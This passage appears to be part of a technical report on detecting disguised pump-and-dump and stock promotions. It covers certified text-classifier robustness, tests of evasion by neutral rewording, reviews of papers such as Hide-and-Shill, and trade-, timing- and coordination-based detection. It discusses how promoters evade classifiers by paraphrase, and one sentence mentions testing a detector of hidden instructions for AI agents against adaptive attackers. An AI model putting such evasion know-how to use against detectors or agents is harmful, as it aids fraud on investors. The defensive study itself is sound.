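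*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) describes a method that creates many versions of a text by replacing each word with one chosen at random from a set of related words. The classifier labels every version, and the most frequent label becomes the final one, a procedure known as a smoothed classifier.

Let g(x, c) be the probability that the original classifier puts a random version of text x in category c. Let P(v) be the set of related words that can replace word v, and assume that this set is the same size for v as for each of its listed synonyms. For each word v, let q(v) be the smallest share of P(v) that also belongs to P(v′), over all listed synonyms v′ of v. For a text with words v₁ to v_L, define

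Q = 1 − q(v₁) × q(v₂) × … × q(v_L).

Ye and colleagues proved that for every text x′ that an evader can make from x by swapping any number of words for listed synonyms,

|g(x′, c) − g(x, c)| ≤ Q for every category c.

If y is the smoothed classifier's verdict on x and z is the runner-up, it follows that the verdict is y for every such x′ whenever

g(x, y) − g(x, z) > 2Q.

The proof works because synonyms share most of their related words. Swapping "buy" for "purchase" hardly changes the pool of random replacements, so it can have little effect on the votes. If q(v) is 0.98 for each word of a ten-word message, Q is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18, and the winning category needs a lead of more than 0.37. The guarantee therefore holds for a vote of 70% to 30% but not for one of 65% to 35%.

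The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one. Because the votes come from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

On film reviews, a synonym attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary BERT classifier from 91% to 20.1%. The smoothed version was guaranteed to be correct on 87.35% of the reviews. A simpler network's guaranteed accuracy on Amazon reviews was only 24.92%. On film reviews, with up to 100 related words per word, that network had a guaranteed accuracy of 81.16% and an ordinary accuracy of 88.09%. Allowing up to 1,000 related words lowered these to 65.13% and 67.54%, because the random versions no longer resembled the original.

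### Rewordings outside the guarantee

The proof covers only texts that an evader can make by swapping single words for listed synonyms. A list built from word similarity might give "purchase" and "acquire" for "buy", but it would not give "portfolio rebalancing", which is also two words rather than one. "This token belongs in every wallet by noon" changes the form of the sentence, so it is outside the guarantee too. The classifier might still catch either message, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The owner could extend the method to cover a new euphemism, but only after discovering it, as with a keyword list.

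Two newer methods, *Text-CRS* (2023) and *CluCERT* (2025), still depend on which words are chosen as similar. *Text-CRS* ranks each word's synonyms by closeness and limits how far down the rankings an evader may go in total across all words. *CluCERT* applies random word replacement to large language models.

*CERT-ED* (2024) randomly deletes parts of the text and, without a synonym list, guarantees that the verdict will stay the same after up to a certain number of insertions, deletions and replacements. Turning the promoter's blunt message into the neutral one takes nine such edits, counted in words. But nine edits can also turn the eight-word blunt message into any other text of up to nine words, including "The weather looks good today". A classifier with a guarantee covering nine edits would have to give all of those texts the same verdict.

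### Designing a sound test

Without a proof that covers paraphrase, the owner of a classifier has to rely on tests, and a test on disguises the classifier saw in training can be very misleading. BERT scored 99.5% on messages with look-alike characters when it had seen such characters in training, but 79.7% when it had not. A sound test therefore uses whole types of disguise that were withheld from training, not just new messages. For euphemisms, this means using expressions, and preferably writers, that are absent from the training data. Huang and colleagues also took their final test messages from a different month than those used in development, because evaders' habits change.

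A test should use an evader who knows about the defence and can respond to it. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik note that earlier detectors of hidden instructions tended to fail once attackers paraphrased with the defence in mind. They tested their own detector against an attacker who could repeatedly try messages on the protected agent, and kept those test attacks out of training. Salman and colleagues tested their ensemble on messages they had disguised beforehand. An evader who could keep trying until all three models passed a message would probably do better. Shi and colleagues went further and trained their cryptocurrency detector against a simulated promoter.

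The test also needs innocent texts in the same style as the disguised ones. Salman and colleagues added only disguised spam to the training data, so BERT could have learned to treat odd characters as a sign of spam. That shortcut does little harm when few innocent senders use such characters, but a similar one would do a lot of harm where promotions are disguised in neutral financial language. A classifier trained on disguised promotions and everyday chat could learn to flag any mention of a portfolio, and it would still get a perfect score on a test made of the same two kinds of text.

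The Korean dataset in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) avoids this by including a neutral and a toxic version of each text, each in plain and disguised wording. A classifier that reacts only to disguise would flag the disguised neutral texts. For the promoter's message, a suitable counterpart is "Some portfolio rebalancing toward bonds looks sensible today".

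Measuring a low false positive rate requires many of these innocent texts. ReCAST's measured rate of 2.8% comes from only 250 innocent messages, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. If a classifier flags none of n innocent texts, its true rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 texts with no false alarms.

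## Neutral wording in place of buy instructions: the cryptocurrency experiments

Organisers of pump-and-dumps sometimes state openly what they are doing. In dedicated Telegram groups, they announce a time, count down to it and then name a coin, which members rush to buy before the price peaks. The organisers write plainly because members who first had to decode the message would buy too late.

For *PumpSense*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) collected 283,017 messages from 39 such groups and found 2,246 that announced the start of a pump. They gave each classifier the message to be classified, along with the five before it and the five after it. They trained the classifiers on older messages and tested them on the most recent fifth.

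| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, using counts of words and word pairs | 71% | 88% | 0.79 | 9.4 microseconds |
| BGE-M3, a language model related to BERT | 89% | 78% | 0.83 | 50 milliseconds |

LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, does almost as well as the semantic model because the announcements share a small vocabulary. "Minutes left" appears in 41% of announcements compared with 2% of other messages, and "will be" appears in 82% compared with 15%. The word "pump" is a weaker clue, since 46% of the other messages in these groups contain it. A GPT model given only instructions reached an F1 of only 0.65, and its results varied a lot with their wording.

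The semantic model therefore adds little when the wording is not disguised. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend LightGBM as a first filter. They expect more sophisticated models to help with obfuscated announcements but leave evasion to future work.

Much of the evidence is in the surrounding messages. LightGBM's F1 was between 0.64 and 0.70 with windows of three messages, and between 0.79 and 0.82 with windows of seven or eleven. If an organiser reworded only the announcement, a classifier could still find the countdown.

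Word matching did fail at a related task, naming the coin. A program that searched for any of 12,000 coin symbols got none of 420 announcements right, because symbols such as FOR and AT are also ordinary words. GPT-4.1 named the right coin 96% of the time.

### Promoters who write for strangers

Promoters on open forums don't announce a pump, because that would warn off the outsiders who are supposed to buy, so researchers need another way to decide which posts are manipulative. In *Detecting Pump&Dump Stock Market Manipulation from Online Forums*, Nam and Skillicorn (2023) used market data to label 18,555 posts from two Reddit forums about penny stocks, which trade for less than $5 a share. They counted a post as part of a pump-and-dump if the stock's price and trading volume then rose unusually far above their average for the previous five days and the price fell back. They excluded the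 steeper half of the price rises because these were more likely to reflect genuine news. That left 3,006 posts, or 16%, labeled as manipulation.

Their best model overall, a neural network trained on posts and comments, caught 76.65% of the manipulative posts and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the others. Its precision was 52.7%, so almost half of its alarms were false. Its accuracy was 85%, but a program that flagged nothing would have reached 84%.

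Some of the errors may come from the labels. The model flagged a post saying that one stock was "about to soar", but the post was labelled innocent because the price did not follow the expected pattern. The model missed a post saying that a healthcare stock was going "to the moon", which was labelled manipulation. The two posts make much the same claim, and their labels differ only because of what the price did later. Such labels record whether a promotion worked or coincided with a price rise, which can differ from what the writer intended.

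### A promoter, its followers and a detector

Hide-and-Shill, which Shi and colleagues released in July 2025, simulates disguised promotion with three kinds of program. The promoter is DeepSeek-32B, a language model that the researchers trained further on manipulative tweets. The followers obey fixed rules, and 70% imitate ordinary users while the rest behave like bots that amplify a post. The detector uses the text, the links between accounts, prices and trading volumes to judge whether each comment in a thread is manipulative. Another language model, Claude 3.5, suggests new tactics to the promoter during the simulation.

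The detector learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out verdicts, receives a reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Its reward for a thread is

r = C × log(1 + |P′ − P| ÷ P) − λI.

C is the number of comments the detector labels correctly, P is the token's price when the post appears, and P′ is the price after a delay, for example 90 minutes. I measures how much the detector's labels depend on the details of its input, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that dependence. The last term reflects the idea that a detector, like an investor, can't process everything in detail.

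If the detector labels eight of ten comments correctly and the price then rises by 20%, it earns 8 × log 1.2, or about 1.46, before the attention cost. If the price moves by only 1%, the same eight verdicts earn 0.08. A fall of 20% is worth as much as a rise of 20%, because the formula uses only the size of the move. The later price affects only how much each correct verdict is worth, since the labels determine which verdicts are correct.

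This makes false alarms cheap in quiet threads, and the simulated market makes honest threads quiet. Shi and colleagues calculate the simulated price as

P′ = P × (1 + 0.3S + 0.5M + ε),

where S is the sentiment of the messages, M is the intensity of the manipulation and ε is random noise. Suppose a promoter's post sounds neutral (S = 0) but has a manipulation intensity of 0.4. Without noise, the price rises by 20%, and each correct verdict is worth 0.18. An honest post in the same neutral tone has an M of 0, so only the noise moves the price. If the noise is 1%, a correct verdict is worth 0.01. The detector then loses about 18 times as much by missing the promotion as by wrongly flagging the honest post.

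Two other parts of the training could reduce this imbalance. The detector first learns from labelled real threads, which include innocent ones. The training algorithm, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also compares each reward with the average of its group:

advantage of action i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ÷ n.

Subtracting a group's average reward can't put price swings of 10% and 1% on a comparable scale, although Shi and colleagues argue that it does. If every reward in a group is ten times as large, so are the differences from the average. The paper later gives a second formula for GRPO that divides by the group's average, which could make the swings comparable, but it is unclear which formula produced the results.

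The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one. Manipulative messages make its prices rise, whereas real promotions often fail and real prices often rise for other reasons.

### The test on 1,000 neutral posts

For the main test of disguised wording, DeepSeek-32B wrote 1,000 promotional posts without the usual keywords. It used phrases such as "value appreciation" instead of "buy", or turned claims into questions. The table compares the share of these posts each system missed with the share of manipulative messages it missed in the paper's general test.

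| System | Main inputs | Missed, general test | Missed, neutral posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Text, account links, prices | 9% | 10.8% |
| Full system without its causal module | Not specified | Not given | 27.4% |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek-32B | Text | 25% | 31.1% |
| Network model | Account links | 31% | 46.3% |
| Sentiment model | Text | 29% | 58.8% |
| Rule-based system | Keywords, engagement, timing | 38% | Not given |

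The most relevant comparison is between the two systems that use only text. The fine-tuned language model missed about six percentage points more of the neutral posts than of the general ones, and the sentiment model missed about 30 points more. This is what one would expect if semantic models resist neutral wording better.

But the sentiment model is an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, rather than a sentiment score of the kind described earlier. It starts from a fixed embedding for each word and learns from examples with manipulation labels, and nothing in its described design restricts it to tone. The result therefore shows that a large language model did better than a small, older network. It is little evidence of how a dictionary of positive and negative words would have done.

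The network model's result is harder to explain. According to its description, it uses each account's age and followers and the interactions between accounts, not the meaning of the messages. A change of wording shouldn't affect it, yet it missed 46.3% of the neutral posts, compared with 31% of the manipulative messages in the general test. The simulated accounts may also have behaved differently, since Shi and colleagues mention promoters who imitate ordinary users' interactions. If so, wording may not explain all of the other systems' losses either.

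DeepSeek-32B also wrote a control group of 1,000 promotional posts with familiar keywords such as "guaranteed return". The paper defines an evasion rate for these posts but gives no results. Comparing their results with those for the disguised posts would have shown how many posts each system missed because of the disguise.

The causal module accounts for most of the full system's lead over the fine-tuned language model. The full system missed 10.8% of the neutral posts, and the language model missed 31.1%. Without the module, the full system missed 27.4%, and the remaining difference from the language model could be chance. Shi and colleagues describe the module as modelling how posts move prices and how promoters adapt to the market, but they don't define it precisely, and the equation they refer to for it is the formula for an influencer's trust score. Because the full system's 10.8% depends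 so heavily on this module, it can't serve as a measure of how well a language model reads disguised text, and the fine-tuned model's 31.1% is closer to one.

Shi and colleagues report a 65.3% reduction in the evasion rate, which they call the average across the baselines. That figure is the reduction against the fine-tuned language model alone, since (31.1 − 10.8) ÷ 31.1 = 0.653. The reductions are 76.7% against the network model and 81.6% against the sentiment model, so the average of the three is 74.5%.

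### Removing one input at a time

A second experiment used the same system with different inputs. The language model features in this table are properties that Llama 3, a language model from Meta, extracts from a text.

| Inputs | F1 |
|---|---|
| Text, language model features and prices | 0.90 |
| Language model features only | 0.78 |
| Text and market data, without language model features | 0.72 |
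| Text only | 0.61 |

Replacing the raw text with the language model's features raised F1 by 0.17, while adding market data to the raw text raised it by 0.11. These results are better evidence for semantic models than the comparison between systems, because fewer things change at once. All three inputs together did better than any smaller set, so the market data contributed something that the language model's features did not.

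Shi and colleagues attribute the value of these features to disguises such as "portfolio rebalancing", but the experiment doesn't establish that, because they don't report how many of its messages were disguised. The features themselves also give reason to doubt it. The four that the paper describes, out of 15, are exaggerated claims, references to unnamed insiders, urgency and appeals to what the community thinks. A language model, unlike a keyword list, can recognise these in many different wordings. But "Some portfolio rebalancing toward this token looks sensible today" contains none of the four, unless "today" counts as urgency.

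The detector's text embeddings also depend partly on trigger words. In training, the researchers gave extra weight to phrases such as "whale buy" and "next 100x", which experts had identified as signs of manipulation. A promoter who avoids those phrases removes some of the evidence the detector was trained to use.

### The same writer in training and testing

The detector had seen similar disguises before the test. DeepSeek-32B also wrote 20,000 posts for the training data, with a 65% rate of keyword disguise, such as "portfolio addition" for "buy". Shi and colleagues describe another 5,000 "stealth" posts, created to improve the training data, in which "value appreciation" replaces words like "moon". The same phrase replaces "buy" in the test. Using such examples is a form of adversarial training and a sensible way to build a detector, but it means the 10.8% measures resistance to disguises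 like those in the training data, written by a model that also produced training posts.

The low figure may have a simpler explanation. The paper's overview of its data lists all 20,000 generated posts as manipulative, so a detector trained on them could have learned to treat DeepSeek's style as a sign of manipulation. This shortcut would have worked on all 1,000 test posts. The 5,000 stealth posts also had to have a perplexity below 45, meaning they were fairly predictable to DeepSeek-32B, and this limit may have made the generated style more uniform. Shi and colleagues interpret the low perplexity as semantic complexity, but it is closer to the opposite.

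The fine-tuned baseline is also DeepSeek-32B, so it might recognise its own style, but the paper doesn't state whether its 100,000 labelled training cases included the generated posts. If they didn't, the gap between 31.1% and 10.8% could partly reflect different training examples.

Real promotions in neutral language were probably scarce in the training data, because the researchers collected their 100,000 real posts by searching for 32 keywords associated with hype, such as "airdrop" and "100x return". Posts that used none of these keywords would not have been collected. The detector therefore learned about neutral promotion mainly from DeepSeek's imitations. Shi and colleagues report no test of whether human readers would take "value appreciation" as a call to buy.

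The paper claims that the detector generalises beyond the tactics in its training data, but the evidence is the detector's performance on the 20,000 generated posts, which the paper lists as part of its own dataset.

### Two figures that are easy to misread

Shi and colleagues report that detection accuracy fell by 27% when simulated promoters switched from keywords such as "moon" to phrases such as "value appreciation". The figure is for a detector trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change a model. The researchers use the result to argue for GRPO. The PPO version presumably had the same inputs as the GRPO version, including the language model's features. If so, semantic detectors, and not only keyword classifiers, can lose accuracy when promoters change their wording. Elsewhere the paper attributes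 a 27% drop to a different cause, the delay between a post and its effect on the price.

In their introduction, Shi and colleagues give the other figure: a 2024 study, they write, found neutral sentiment scores for 73% of manipulative tweets, which still triggered price spikes within two hours. The article they cite is about how volumetric graphics affect the engagement of broadcast media professionals. Its title has nothing to do with tweets or markets, so for now the 73% is only their assertion. The next claim in the same paragraph, that simulated manipulators learned to get past an LSTM detector within 15 days, cites an article about scaling smart contracts. If the 73% figure were right, a filter that looked for an excited tone would miss almost three quarters of manipulative tweets.

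The introduction cites *Online Fake News Opinion Spread and Belief Change* (2024), a review of research on how fake news spreads and changes what people believe, for the 8.7% share of manipulation. The figure doesn't depend on that review, because Shi and colleagues also report it as the share of manipulation-related threads in their own data. But they used hype keywords to find the threads, so the share in ordinary discussion of cryptocurrencies could be quite different.

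### Keyword lists and honest posts

The paper gives no evasion rate for its rule-based system, which combines 52 suspicious phrases with checks on engagement and timing. A plain list of those phrases would probably have missed nearly all the neutral posts, because DeepSeek-32B was prompted to avoid the usual keywords, but that wouldn't show how often real promoters avoid them. The spam experiments by Salman and colleagues, described earlier, are better evidence on keyword features because they compared results for the same messages before and after each change.

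A more serious gap is that the test did not measure the false positive rate on honest posts in the same neutral style, since all 1,000 test posts were manipulative. One of the paper's examples of disguised manipulation is "Aren't these tokens undervalued?", which an honest investor might also ask.

The general test gives a rough idea of the false positive rate on other messages. The full system had 90% precision and 91% recall on that test, but the paper doesn't report what proportion of the test messages were manipulative. These scores imply that the system wrongly flagged about 1% of the innocent messages if 8.7% of the test messages were manipulative, and about 10% if half were.

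Its other scores suggest that the proportion was much closer to half. For each system, Shi and colleagues report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulative message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. With recall r and false positive rate f, the AUC is at least

(1 + r − f) ÷ 2,

as long as the scores rank messages no worse than chance on either side of the threshold. The rule-based system had a recall of 62% and a precision of 55%. With 8.7% manipulation, its false positive rate would have been about 5% and its AUC at least 0.79, but the reported AUC is 0.63. With half the messages manipulative, the false positive rate would have been 51% and the minimum AUC 0.56, which is consistent with the reported value.

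If the test set was balanced, the full system's F1 of 0.90 would fall to about 0.61 in a stream with 8.7% manipulation, even with the same recall and false positive rate, because its precision would fall from 90% to 46%.

The full system caught 892 of the 1,000 neutral promotions, a recall of 89.2%. At that recall, it would catch 776 of the 870 manipulative messages in a set of 10,000 neutrally worded ones. Its precision would depend on how many of the 9,130 honest messages it flagged, which can't be estimated because the false positive rate for neutral posts is missing.

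| False positive rate on honest messages | Honest messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 89% |
| 5% | 457 | 63% |
| 10% | 913 | 46% |
| 20% | 1,826 | 30% |

At any false positive rate above 8.5%, most of the alarms would be false. Such rates are realistic for this kind of text. Nam and Skillicorn's network wrongly flagged 13.3% of the innocent posts from penny-stock forums, where nobody had selected posts for neutral wording. If 8.7% of those posts had been manipulative instead of 16%, the network's precision would be about 35%.

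## Evidence that rewording cannot change: timing, accounts and trades

A promoter of a pump-and-dump scheme can easily replace "buy" with "portfolio rebalancing", but the scheme still fails unless other people buy the token and the organisers then sell theirs. A sharp price rise also requires many people to buy at about the same time. These actions leave records of who traded, when accounts posted and which accounts acted together, and rewording the messages does not change those records.

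### Orders placed in a rush

In *The Doge of Wall Street*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2021) built a detector that uses only trades. Members of a pump group want to buy before the price climbs, so they tend to place market orders, which buy immediately at whatever prices sellers are asking. More cautious investors set a maximum price. The exchange Binance does not publish order types, so the researchers treated all trades completed in the same millisecond as one order, which they called a rush order.

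They divided trading into short intervals and calculated the average and variation of rush orders, volume and price over a moving window. They then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to detect whether a pump had started. They tested it on 317 pumps that organisers had announced for Binance.

| Method | Interval | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rule using price and volume | 1 hour | 52.1% | 78.8% |
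| Random forest | 5 seconds | 94.6% | 72.9% |
| Random forest | 25 seconds | 98.2% | 91.2% |

Organisers often revealed the coin's name in a distorted image so that trading bots could not read it. Many text classifiers would miss the name too, but members rush to buy however they learn it.

The test covered only the day of each pump and the days just before and after it. On the other days in the data, the detector raised 86 alarms that the researchers could not match to any announcement. They believe virtually all of these were pumps by groups that had deleted their messages or that nobody was monitoring. If all 86 were false alarms, the overall precision would be about 76%.

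### Similar language, different timing

Moura, Paoletti and colleagues (2027), in *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity*, searched for pumps without starting from known pump groups. They used more than 20 million messages from 14,499 public Telegram channels, posted between July 2021 and July 2022, and selected events in five steps:

1. A language model related to BERT removed messages that matched a coin's name but had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Some coins have names such as Jesus and Skate.
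2. The researchers compared each coin's daily mentions with the average for nearby days. Their settings required about 3.5 times that average, which gave 9,799 bursts.
3. They looked for a sudden jump in price or volume at the time of the day's first mention, using the 90 minutes on either side. They found 302 jumps.
4. They compared these coins with Bitcoin and with coins tied to the dollar, to exclude movements of the whole market. That left 120 events.
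5. They labelled an event a likely pump-and-dump if more than 70% of the price rise reversed or if trading volume fell below 30% of its peak. This applied to 47 events, and they called the other 73 sustained market reactions.

The labels describe market behaviour. Nobody confirmed that organisers had planned the 47 events, and an event could qualify because trading nearly stopped, even if the price held steady.

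Moura and colleagues compared the language using the most frequent word pairs and six categories from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words by psychological meaning. The categories included certainty, reward and positive emotion. None differed significantly between the two groups, and the researchers call the pump-and-dump messages "linguistically indistinguishable from organic discussions".

That conclusion goes further than the test supports. Word pairs and dictionary categories are keyword and sentiment features, and the researchers did not train a semantic model to separate the two groups. The result confirms that word counts are weak but leaves open whether a semantic model would do better. Many of the messages also probably didn't come from promoters. One published example from a suspected pump is an automated alert that the price had already risen 14.81%.

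The researchers measured timing as the interval between each message and the price peak. In the suspected pumps, the median message came 256 seconds before the peak. In the sustained reactions, it came 868 seconds after it, a difference of almost 19 minutes.

The two distributions still overlap a lot, and the largest gap between their cumulative shares was 27 percentage points. If both kinds of message were equally common, judging each message by a single time cutoff would be right at most 64% of the time. Timing is probably more useful for judging a whole event, since the suspected pumps drew about 930 messages each.

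A message posted before the peak may not have started the rise. Prices in the suspected pumps climbed for an average of 14.6 minutes, so someone posting four minutes before the peak could have been reacting to a price that was already rising. The method also can't raise a live alarm in its present form, because its test for bursts uses mentions from up to six days afterwards.

### Improbably successful traders

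Trading records can also expose people who communicate in code. The SEC (2017) charged seven people over trading ahead of 30 corporate deals. It alleged that an IT employee at a large bank had leaked information about the deals, and that the group used code words, shell companies and an encrypted app with self-destructing messages.

The investigation began with trading data. The SEC's analysts search for patterns such as "improbably successful trading across different securities over time". Two of the accused, both inexperienced traders, had allegedly turned less than $100,000 into more than $2 million in just over a year.

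If each trade has an even chance of making a profit, luck alone would give about 1,000 out of a million traders 10 profitable trades in a row, but only about one of them 20 in a row. A long record is therefore much stronger evidence than a short one, but by the time it exists, the traders have already made most of their profit. The alleged trading in the 2017 case lasted two and a half years. Changing the code word would not have changed the trading record, nor would replacing "flights" have done so in the SEC's May 2026 case.

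The announcement does not mention how many innocent traders the same search flagged.

### Alarms that come too late

Pumps happen much faster than insider trading, but the evidence can still arrive late. Mahrous and Di Pietro report that earlier market-based methods detected pumps tens of seconds to minutes after abnormal trading began. La Morgia and colleagues examined one pump second by second. Its two main waves of buying came two seconds apart, and someone was already selling heavily during the first, so an alarm after 25 seconds would have been too late for those buyers.

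It could still help outsiders, who usually hear about the coin later. In the suspected pumps that Moura and colleagues studied, people who bought at the peak and held to the end of the observation period lost an average of 14.84%.

In *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, Gafarov (2026) looked for coordinated accounts on pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a cryptocurrency token in seconds. Without using any message text, the study linked accounts that repeatedly bought the same new tokens, received money from the same source or signed transactions together. It found 23,710 groups in 88.3 hours of data.

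Tokens bought by certain large teams were two to four times as likely as others to attract 20 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. This is only an association, and the teams may have picked tokens that were already doing well. Many of the signals came when the token had already attracted 20 SOL, and they added no information beyond the token's early trading. Gafarov does not call any group manipulative, because trading records don't show intent.

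### Innocent crowds and busy accounts

People can rush to buy the same thing without a secret plan. In January 2021, Dogecoin's price rose more than 800% in 24 hours. La Morgia and colleagues think a short Reddit post set off the rise, although its author rarely wrote about finance. They call such events crowd pumps, which have no central leadership and whose participants often urge one another to hold the coin rather than sell. Rush orders also jumped a week later, after Elon Musk tweeted about Dogecoin, so a detector that relies on them can react to popular enthusiasm as well as to fraud.

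Accounts can also look coordinated because they are very active. Two accounts that each post hundreds of hashtags will share many popular ones. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) therefore compared each pair's similarity with the similarity expected by chance for two accounts that active. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs had almost the same similarity, about 0.74. The probability of a similarity at least that high arising by chance was under 1% for the quieter pair but over 90% for the busier one.

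### Promoters who stagger their posts

A promoter who knows that a platform checks timing can spread the posts out. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured the effect in *TeleTwin* by adding fictional political campaigns to real Telegram data. Each campaign had 5 to 20 invented channels, and a language model wrote their ordinary posts and campaign messages. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a campaign channel scores higher than a real one.

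| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Each channel paraphrases | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | All within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Meaning, using embeddings | Four campaign posts a day per channel | 1.00 | One a day, with vague claims | 0.87–0.94 |

Staggering the posts made the timing detector no better than chance. Comparing meanings worked for every campaign with four posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. This is good evidence that semantic models can detect paraphrases when they compare many accounts. However, the perfect score may overstate the method's accuracy, because one language model wrote all the campaign channels' posts, including ordinary posts based on the same headlines.

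The quieter campaigns were much harder to find than you would expect from their AUC. At most one of the ten highest-ranked channels belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, catching 80% of the campaign channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of real channels. News aggregators were among the most likely to be flagged, because they relay the same sources.

Staggering posts probably hurts a pump-and-dump more than a political campaign. A campaign can persuade people slowly, but a promoter who spreads posts over six hours also spreads out the buying, which makes a sharp price rise less likely.

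Many other kinds of harmful text involve no trades, but a platform that filters abuse or medical misinformation can still use an account's history, such as repeated attempts to post a blocked message. When a new account posts a single insult, the platform has almost nothing to examine except the words.

### Combining text and behaviour in one score

Hide-and-Shill used price movements in the reward that trained its detector. A simpler method is to give each kind of evidence a score from 0 to 1 and add the scores with fixed weights. Neela (2025), in *AIMM*, does this for stocks discussed on Reddit:

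risk = 0.25 × number of posts + 0.15 × positive sentiment + 0.20 × bot-like accounts + 0.20 × coordination + 0.20 × unusual trading.

AIMM's coordination component depends on wording, because it measures the share of pairs of posts that are nearly identical. If ten accounts post the same sentence, all 45 pairs match, but if each account paraphrases it, perhaps none will. Promoters who paraphrase and keep a neutral tone could lower the score by up to 0.35 without changing their behaviour. Neela lists light paraphrasing among the ways to evade the system.

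Neela tested the components on data from January 2021, when Reddit users helped drive up the price of GameStop shares. Removing coordination lowered the average daily score by 16.3%, more than removing any other component, and Neela concludes that coordination contributes most to early warning. But an average score is a poor measure of warning, and removing the bot component had a larger effect on the number of high-risk days, which fell from four to two, compared with three when coordination was removed.

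The labelled data are also very limited, covering only 33 days of trading in individual stocks, three of which count as manipulation. AIMM caught none of the three at its default threshold. Historical Reddit data were unavailable, so Neela generated artificial figures to match published accounts of the events, including their signs of coordination. The test therefore partly measures what Neela put into the data. The reported warning time for GameStop is 9 days in one analysis and 22 in another. A rule using only market data identified the high-risk days better, with an AUC of 0.863 compared with AIMM's 0.647, but gave no advance warning.

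An invented score for the promoter's messages shows what behavioural evidence can add:

score = 0.4 × text + 0.3 × timing + 0.3 × trades.

The text scores are the ones used earlier, 0.83 for the blunt message and 0.31 for the neutral one, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Message | Text | Timing | Trades | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt promotion | 0.83 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.84 | Flagged |
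| Neutral promotion | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.63 | Flagged |
| Neutral promotion, before anyone has bought | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.39 | Passed |
| Neutral promotion, staggered | 0.31 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | Passed |
| Honest neutral post on a quiet day | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | Passed |
| Honest neutral post during the pump | 0.31 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.57 | Flagged |

Once the buying has started, a promoter who posts in step with others can't avoid detection by rewording alone, because even a text score of 0 would leave a total of 0.51. But the same evidence counts against an honest investor who comments while the price is rising. To tell the two apart, the classifier would need data on whether the writer bought before posting and sold afterwards. An exchange or a regulator may be able to get that data, but a social network usually can't.

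For each indicator, such as shared links or hashtags, Silva and colleagues calculate the probability that two accounts would be at least this similar by chance, then multiply the probabilities. Suppose one pair of accounts has probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 for three indicators, and another has 0.05, 0.80 and 0.90. The products are 0.001 and 0.036, so the first pair is more suspicious, although the lowest probability is 0.05 for both. The product is useful only for ranking pairs, because the indicators are not independent.

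The researchers tested the method on nine Twitter datasets, each including accounts linked to a state influence operation. The best version multiplied the evidence both across indicators and across each account's possible partners. Its AUC averaged about 0.75 but ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing.
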